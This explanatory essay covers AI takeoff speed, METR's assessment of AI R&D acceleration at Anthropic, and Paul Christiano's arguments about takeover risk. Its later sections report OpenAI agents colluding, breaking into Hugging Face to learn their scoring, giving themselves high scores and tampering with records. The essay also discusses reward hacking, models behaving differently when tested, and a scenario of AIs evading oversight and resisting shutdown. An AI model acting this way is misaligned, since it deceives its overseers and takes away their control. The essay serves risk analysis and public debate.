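Growth can also be faster than exponential when every generation takes the same time. If each generation takes three months and doubles the AI's ability, the AI is 16 times as capable after a year. If the gains instead grow from twofold to fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, it is 1,024 times as capable.

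In Ord's example from the previous section, each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the workforce, which gives the equation dA/dt = A × log A. The table compares this with exponential growth with the same starting level and speed. The unit of time could be a month or a decade.

| Time | Exponential growth | dA/dt = A × log A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | about 520 |
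| 2 | 1,000 | about 24 million |
| 3 | 10,000 | about 10²⁰ |

For people trying to keep control of such an AI, it would make little difference that A stayed finite.

Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up until generation times stop shrinking, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and later level off. He warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous. His result gives good reason to doubt predictions of infinite growth, but much less reason to doubt a hard takeoff.

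### Training runs

The most obvious obstacle to short generations is the time it takes to train a new model. If every generation needed a new training run of three months or more, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI did the rest of the work.

Better software could shorten training runs, but that would leave less of the gain for improving the model. If training became four times as efficient, a company could train a model as good as its last one in about 23 days instead of 90. It could also keep the 90-day run and get a much better model, or train for 45 days with twice the effective computing power of the previous run.

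*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought research note, concludes that if progress would otherwise accelerate, retraining would delay the acceleration without stopping it, because companies could gradually shorten their training runs.

The delay could still be large. In the note's spreadsheet model, an explosion that starts with 100-day training runs takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months under all but very extreme assumptions. One that starts with 30-day runs takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods. If the figures are about right, training time makes a takeoff within days or weeks unlikely, but one lasting most of a year is still possible.

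Companies can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch, by giving it better tools or continuing its training after the main run. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could do this repeatedly with the same model, but say it is unclear how much these methods can improve it. If most of the possible gains are available this way, the Forethought figures are too long. If these gains soon run out, companies will have to go back to full training runs.

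### Tasks that people still have to do

Automation can also leave some of the research to people. If people still do a tenth of the work at human speed, research as a whole can go at most 10 times as fast, or 100 times as fast if they do only a hundredth.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this reasoning to science as a whole. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% is a series of insights that each depend on the one before, automating the routine work makes science at most about ten times as fast. The paper attributes this limit to the structure of discovery rather than to any weakness in AI, because more agents can't speed up a sequence of insights. This is a good argument against relying on more agents alone, but an AI that thought faster than people could work through the same sequence in less time, so the speedup could exceed ten times.

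*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes that the human share shrinks as AI improves, so the kind of improvement matters. If software only becomes more efficient, a company can run more copies of the same AI, but people must still do the tasks it can't. If a tenth of the work is left to people, even a billion copies couldn't make the work go more than ten times faster. A more capable AI could take over some of the remaining tasks and raise that limit.

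People would therefore slow a takeoff less if AI quickly learned to do their remaining tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek find that fast enough automation would overcome such bottlenecks.

The same four economists ran a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. This is much longer than a few months, but progress could still become very fast near the end. If the pace followed the simple equation from the previous section and reached infinity after exactly six years, progress would be only twice as fast as at the start after three years, but 12 times as fast with six months to go.

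### Data

Collecting new data could take longer than developing new software. Forethought considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. The writer looked for data shortages that would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating and was sceptical that any would.

AI research is less exposed to this problem because AI can generate much of the data it needs for that work. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that argues most progress in algorithms helps models get more out of the data they have. If so, better software would ease the shortage.

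Ord doubts that today's methods would produce an AI good at everything, even with unlimited computing power, because many fields have no clear way to score an answer. A lack of data could therefore delay the end of a takeoff even while AI research was going extremely fast. An AI that had mastered only some fields could still be dangerous if they included hacking or weapons design.

### Speed and height

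A shortage of computing power, long training runs and unautomated tasks could each make a takeoff last years instead of months. A hard takeoff requires all three to be mild enough, or AI to find ways around them quickly. The shortage of computing power would be the hardest to escape if experiments have to match the largest models in scale, because even very good AI researchers could not build new chip factories in a few months. Training time looks more like a delay, since companies can shorten their runs.

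Other limits would determine how far a takeoff could go. Ord says that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and that even an ideal neural network may be far from the best use of its computing power. These limits need not slow the early stages at all, and would prevent a hard takeoff only if AI reached them before it became superintelligent.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, once AI can do all AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching such a limit. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Nobody knows whether six years' worth of progress beyond that point would be enough for superintelligence. Ord adds that progress could stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that began the process, so an explosion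 at one company might stop well short of the level another could reach.

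## What has been measured inside the laboratories

Nearly all the estimates in the last two sections come from public data, such as counts of papers and press reports of spending. AI companies know much more about their own research, including how good their unreleased models are and how much of that research AI does. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of this information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

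METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. They therefore depended on scores that Anthropic supplied. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had a financial interest in the result.

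### A steeper line

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of this finding depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

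In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no other change of pace. He says someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much.

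| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---:|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 document | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The second row comes mainly from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks. According to Brinsa, METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. If the value were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain.

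METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, so that including them distorts the comparison. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

There is also a question about the shape of the curve. In a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well. The chart's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Suppose the index had risen at the old rate for six months, jumped 9 points, and then risen at 1.63 times the old rate for another six months. The total would be

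7.5 + 9 + 12.2 ≈ 29 points.

This equals a year's gain at the doubled rate. But if the jump came from a larger model and won't happen again soon, the pace from now on is 1.63 times the old one.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that the pace had probably about doubled on well-specified tasks. METR had not expected a large acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

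### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could have caused the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

Hiring may also explain some of the acceleration. One employee told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. It calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree on what the figure should be.

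The timing fits METR's view of late 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing for himself, reports that code output per Anthropic contributor was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Test scores began rising faster in October 2025, before most of this increase, so AI is a more plausible explanation for why progress stayed fast in 2026 than for why it sped up.

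So far AI has mostly helped people do research. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

Anthropic's measurements are consistent with this. The company rates AI's involvement in its AI research on a scale from none to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while people supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but Claude was not fully autonomous in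 any area that Anthropic measured.

A quarter of the work is not enough to double the pace. If the 26% represents researchers' time and Claude did all of it instantly, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

as fast. If AI has caused most of a doubling, much of the gain must come from helping with work that people still lead.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the rise from 1% to 26% and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly reach nearly full automation by the end of that year. But the figures cover only six months, and the tasks that were easiest to hand over probably went first. Anthropic also acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

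### Why staff report twelvefold gains

Anthropic's employees describe a much bigger change. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was twice the gain they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Employees voted with emoji and put little thought into their answers. People can also be badly wrong about their own speed. Kwa recalls that in an earlier METR experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In February 2026 METR said its follow-up experiment could no longer measure the gains from AI properly, because they could be much higher among the programmers and tasks missing from its sample.

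Anthropic's earlier staff surveys had weaknesses too. In May, METR reviewed the one in the company's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

Gains in speed can also exceed gains in value. In another METR survey from May, the typical participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they hardly matter. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. A task like that might take a twentieth of the time it used to, but nobody would have bothered with it before.

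Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what even a literal fourfold gain would mean. AI would help Anthropic as much as having no AI but employees who did four hours of work every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

Even a real gain for each researcher would shrink at the level of the company, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a simple model to estimate how much. He starts with the eightfold rise in code and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. Each researcher's output then rises by

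8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

For the company as a whole, he uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, research speeds up by

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times.

The same formulas can be used to check the staff's twelvefold figure. If researchers had become 12 times as productive in everything they do, the company's research would go 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast, about double METR's estimate. If only the coding half of their work had improved that much, each researcher's output would rise about 3.5-fold and the company's research would go almost exactly twice as fast.

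That match is partly luck, because both the half and the 0.55 are guesses. Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. AI may also write longer code for the same result. If its code is 1.83 times as long, Kwa's rough central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and each researcher's gain falls to around twofold. Still, employees could honestly report very large gains in part of their work while the company's progress only doubled.

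### What METR could not publish

METR also looked for limits that would soon stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. This is directly relevant to the previous section, where Whitfill and Wu could not tell from outside the laboratories whether a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion.

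METR is not confident in this finding, though, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A limit might also appear only at higher speeds. In the previous section's example with σ at 0.5, unlimited researchers could at most double the research effort. A laboratory with that limit could look unconstrained until shortly before reaching it.

Readers can't examine the evidence on bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that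 the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

His second reason is plausible, since instructions for speeding up AI research would be dangerous for the same reasons as the research itself. But METR says the redactions leave the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They matter much more for the 80% figure and the finding on bottlenecks than for the 1.9 figure, for which METR published a chart of the scores that outsiders have already redrawn.

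Bot Mutiny reports two other facts that bear on METR's independence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### Anthropic's own warning line

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough "to make two years of progress in one." By then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

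In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators.

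METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside its main assessment. In the review, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further, saying that from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

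In a technical document from April 2026, Anthropic described the relevant change as a sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. Whether that has happened may depend on how one counts. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8 times the old rate. That would be just short of a doubling, and METR's uncertainty about both numbers is far larger than the gap.

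Kwa's more basic objection is that the threshold counts only AI's contribution, while safety work has to keep up with the total pace of research, whatever the cause. If Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold over two years and AI's contribution just reached the threshold, by his formula the two together would make research about five times as fast.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

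### Evidence that points the other way

In April 2026, as Kwa notes, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. An agent that programs well but can't judge which ideas are worth testing could still double the pace of a laboratory where people choose the questions and interpret the results, though it could not run the laboratory without them.

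Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. They published the estimate in September 2026, before METR's findings came out.

METR's findings don't contradict their estimate, which concerns acceleration that would continue without growth in human labour or computing power. Anthropic had more of both in 2026 than in 2025. METR measured how fast the company moved while these inputs were growing, so its findings can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

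Their estimate also relies on engineers' own reports, a kind of evidence METR found hard to interpret. But their finding that the loop is getting stronger is consistent with METR's evidence of faster progress in 2026.

Better data exist. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish how fast algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending, and how many technical advances come from AI. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, but the company redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress.

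Tests of real work may also show less dramatic progress than the index does. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than influential forecasts predict. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures. METR likewise says that its index might overstate real progress because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, though the index has also sometimes understated AI's practical effects.

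### What a doubling means for a hard takeoff

Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself produce a hard takeoff. If superintelligence were ten years away at the old pace, it would be five years away at the new one, which would still be a gradual takeoff. A hard takeoff would require the pace to keep rising.

For its main result, METR compared the average slope before October 2025 with the average slope since. A single lasting boost and the first year of an explosion would both make the line steeper, so this comparison can't distinguish between them. The table uses invented growth rates to show three ways the pace could develop from here.

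| Pace from now on | Pace after three years | Progress made in those three years, at the old rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays at twice the old rate | 2 times | 6 years' worth |
| Rises steadily by 1 each year | 5 times | 10.5 years' worth |
| Doubles every year | 16 times | about 20 years' worth |

In the last case, progress would reach ten times the old rate after about 2.3 years. Mowshowitz says that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. That would require a much faster rise than any in the table, or a sudden gain when AI takes over the last tasks that people do.

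METR thinks further acceleration is a significant risk, partly because it saw no strong diminishing returns. It also says its estimate could be too low, and one reason it gives is that some growth rates have recently increased. However, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so part of the doubling could be a return to normal.

The result is evidence against one sceptical view, that AI helps individual programmers but has no noticeable effect on how fast AI improves. That view was easier to defend before November 2026. It could still be right if the true value is at the bottom of METR's range, but METR's best estimate makes it unlikely, at least for well-specified tasks at one company.

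The next few models should provide more evidence. If Anthropic's scores keep rising by about 29 points a year while its computing power and AI use grow, the loop has probably given research a large boost without running away. If the scores rise by 40 points in the next year and 60 in the year after, a single boost will no longer explain the gains. Outsiders would need scores for unreleased models to see this acceleration in time, and Anthropic decides whether to share those.

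## Whether a fast takeoff would end in permanent loss of control

METR measured how fast AI is improving, but whether fast improvement would end in catastrophe depends on what the new systems try to do and whether people could still stop them. Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, took up this question in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto named after Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation announced that he would sit on its Safety and Security Committee. He gave the lectures in his own name.

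In the transcript he published with Wiblin, Christiano says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do today. He says anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. A takeover by this definition need not kill anyone.

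### How training could produce goals nobody chose

Companies train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more common. But a grader can only score what it can detect, so bad work that looks good to the grader gets the same score as good work.

Training can favour cheating when a task is hard. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work succeeds 10% of the time, and that success scores 1 and failure scores 0. Cheating scores 1 unless the grader notices, in which case it scores 0. Cheating then scores higher on average unless the grader catches more than 90% of it. If the developers subtract a point for each cheat they catch, that threshold falls to 45%, but training then also favours whatever kinds of cheating the grader misses. Wiblin's summary of the lectures describes this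 happening in practice, with models sometimes learning to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

The argument for a takeover depends on a system that chooses whatever actions it predicts will raise its score, including actions that never came up in training. A model with a few bad habits is not much of a threat to humanity, but a system like this would have a reason to seek control over the people who grade it, because they can lower its score, retrain it or shut it down. Christiano wrote in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026) that this had long seemed possible in theory, and he thinks recent incidents show that the possibility is more than theoretical.

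Training can also have effects that no grader rewarded. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* reports that a language model began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice after narrow training by a team under Owain Evans, an earlier Hinton lecturer. Evans calls this "emergent misalignment". It shows that developers can't always predict what a model will learn from its training, though praising dictators doesn't imply that a model is planning anything.

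The weakest part of the argument is the step from behaviour to lasting goals. A model that scores well might be trying to help, trying to score well, or following a collection of habits with no single aim. Even a model that cared only about its score might care only about its score on the current task, which would give it little reason to hold on to power afterwards. Mowshowitz largely agrees with Christiano but lists several ways the argument could fail. For example, an AI might lose interest in further control once it got its reward, or decide that a takeover was too risky.

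### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on this question comes from the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's agents were supposed to take their hacking tests separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) gives Christiano's account of why. The agents found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks and realised they would lose marks if the evaluators found out, so they broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had effectively taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

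METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident. In its August report, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. That fits Christiano's idea of a system that pursues the score itself. The motive is also narrow, since an agent could try to learn how a test is scored without having any goal beyond the test. METR's conclusion is uncertain, though, because investigators have to infer motives from what agents did and wrote, and these agents had tried to tamper with their own records.

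According to Wiblin's summary, the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. In October, Christiano told BetaKit that this and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms" (*Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*).

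OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some of its training. But it did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. People could still correct the problem once they knew about it, but the incident provides little evidence about whether they could correct a system that was trying to hide the problem from them.

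### How a takeover might unfold

Christiano asks what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028. In the scenario El Diario de Sonora reports, AI systems come to treat human interference as the main risk to their plans. They would prefer people to be distracted, fewer people to be watching, and the computers people rely on to be compromised. They might take control of one company, spread to others, recruit human allies and keep gaining power until people no longer decided anything important.

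The AI systems in this scenario are much more capable than today's. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the board member's view that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. They could attack computer networks, manipulate people, invent weapons, and take over existing robots and other equipment. A fast takeoff could produce such systems sooner. Christiano expects that within six months of fully automating AI research, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the transformer.

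Mowshowitz thinks many people will doubt that one incident at a company could escalate like this. He considers this a central disagreement and sides with Christiano. If an AI can most reliably get a high score by controlling the grading, and people would undo that control once they noticed, then the AI has a reason to take over more of the company to protect that control. It then has the same reason to extend its control outside the company.

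Each of these steps could fail, but an AI might get many tries. Suppose one attempt has a 2% chance of leading to a takeover. If 50 attempts took place and nobody learned anything from the failures, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

People would learn from failures, and after a serious one they might make the next much less likely. The total risk therefore depends on whether safety measures improve faster than the AI does, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to learn from each failure.

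### Why shutting the systems down could fail

People could probably stop a misbehaving model in one data centre by switching off the computers it runs on. But Christiano argues that people might not notice the problem in time, might not agree on what to do about it, or might find that stopping meant giving up too much.

Tests may not reveal the problem. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, since a model that behaves well because it expects someone to be watching will pass the same tests as one that always behaves well.

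Even if a government did notice, it would need other people to cooperate. Christiano thinks an AI could recruit allies and play people with conflicting aims against one another. If officials tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or a government or company was abusing its power. "It's going to be very unclear what is happening", he said. By then, companies and armies might also depend on AI and fear giving it up while their rivals kept theirs.

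Theft could make it impossible to stop AI development, because a foreign rival that stole a company's methods could carry on after the company slowed down for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano thinks securing their systems would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have done so, though he admits that few people share this view.

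A hard takeoff might not leave much time to secure AI models. Gibbs reports that Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. A company that began securing its models only when it saw the acceleration could finish too late.

These reasons why a shutdown might fail apply much more to systems that have already spread, or that many people depend on, than to a new model inside one company. In July, OpenAI could act without persuading a legislature or a foreign government. Whether people could stop a more dangerous system would depend largely on whether they noticed the danger while one company could still deal with it alone.

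### Christiano's estimates

Christiano has given several estimates since September, and news reports often leave out the conditions attached to them. He gave some in his personal statement, one in the first lecture, and the rest in an interview that Patel published on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---:|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
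| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% | All things considered |
| 9 November | AI takeover | About 50% | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | Significantly above 10% | Developers go full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
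| 16 November | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Developers do not slow down |

The 50% figure had no time limit. Wells (2026) reports it in *Driverless* as the chance over the next three years, which fits the claim that opened the lecture. Christiano said he hoped the true probability was much lower, because he did not expect people to build AI in the fastest possible way. But he thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic government policies.

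It is hard to tell how much his estimate for the next year rose between September and November. By ratio, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so someone who compares risks that way could already have called it "more like 10%". He has become more worried about speed, though. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that over two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence.

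The November estimates also give a rough idea of how dangerous he thinks a fast takeoff would be. If the 10% comes entirely from cases where superintelligence arrives within the year, and the chance of that is one in three, then

10% / 33% ≈ 30%

of those cases end in a takeover by the end of the year. This is only a rough calculation, because the one in three assumes that nobody slows down and the 10% does not. At full speed the share would be higher. He also told Patel it was "quite likely" that people would become unable to control AI at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and some of those losses of control could lead to a takeover after the year was over.

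### What surveys find

Other experts give very different numbers, partly because they are estimating different things. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Christiano's estimate covers one year and includes takeovers that most people survive.

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The answers apparently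 depended on how the question drew attention to the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These estimates still differed by about a factor of eight after the two groups had months to exchange arguments.

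These surveys came before the incidents and rapid progress of 2026, so the same people might answer differently now. Still, they show that alarm about AI was not confined to a few activists, and that superforecasters, who have good records of prediction, were much less worried than the experts. Superforecasters may be better at avoiding exaggerated fears, but their success in predicting elections and oil prices might not carry over to something that has never happened.

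Christiano said in the lecture that any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model to rely on and no set of similar past events to count. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year, but nobody has seen a superintelligence.

A year without an AI takeover would be weak evidence about whose risk estimate is right. Suppose one person puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first person then expects no takeover with 90% probability, and the second with 99%. If none happens, someone who began by trusting them equally should give the first person 48% of their trust instead of 50%. Smaller incidents and measurements of AI progress will be much better evidence.

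Infobae cites a comment by Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, although Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to consider only that. Christiano runs a non-profit in this field, but a commenter on his personal statement recalls him as the leading voice for the view that alignment was comparatively easy. He now says his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress. A change of mind by a relative optimist is somewhat better evidence than another warning from someone who has always expected the worst, but the reasons he gives matter more than either.

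### What could keep people in control

Physical limits make a quick takeover harder. An AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, and people currently provide all three. If it killed the people who run the power stations, it would soon lose its computers, unless it had already built enough robots to do their work. Building those robots could take years, even if the software took only months to become superhuman. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, also expect the physical world to slow it down.

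Christiano's scenario partly avoids this problem, because his AI systems use people and machines that already exist. A dictator doesn't need to know how to do everyone's job, and perhaps an AI wouldn't either. Physical limits are therefore a better argument against rapid extinction than against rapid loss of control. These limits might also give people time to regain control, if enough of them understood what had happened and could still organise.

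**Defenders would have AI too.** Banks, armies and rival companies could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems and watch for attacks. This would help most if many organisations had AI of similar ability. But in a hard takeoff, the leading company's newest system might be far ahead of anything the defenders had, at least for a while.

The defenders would also have to trust their own AI. Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will depend on AI to check other AI. A company can give two models opposing incentives by training one to catch the other's mistakes and rewarding it for each one it finds, but the company can't assume the models will stay opposed. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but hundreds of them cooperated. The attack went ahead even though about 500 agents did not join it.

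**AI could help solve alignment.** Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have already solved one AI safety research problem better than human experts. Summarising his interview with Christiano, Patel writes that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI to find the answer during the intelligence explosion. Christiano puts his own organisation's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

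Even if each approach is unlikely to work, the odds that at least one will can still be good. If four approaches each had a 30% chance and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one worked would be 76%. But they might fail together, for example if they all depended on people being able to tell whether an AI was hiding something. People would also have to find a solution before the systems became too capable for anyone to check whether it worked. That would be easier in a slow takeoff, while in a fast one companies might have to pause development and use the AI they already have for safety work.

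### Disaster and extinction

An AI disaster could be terrible without being existential. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament separately estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put it at 12% and the median superforecaster at about 2%, four to six times their figures for extinction. Even forecasters who took an AI catastrophe seriously mostly expected some of humanity to survive it.

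Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if the survivors could not keep the environment habitable, but he does not say that everyone would. He objects to a takeover even if nobody dies, because people would no longer govern themselves.

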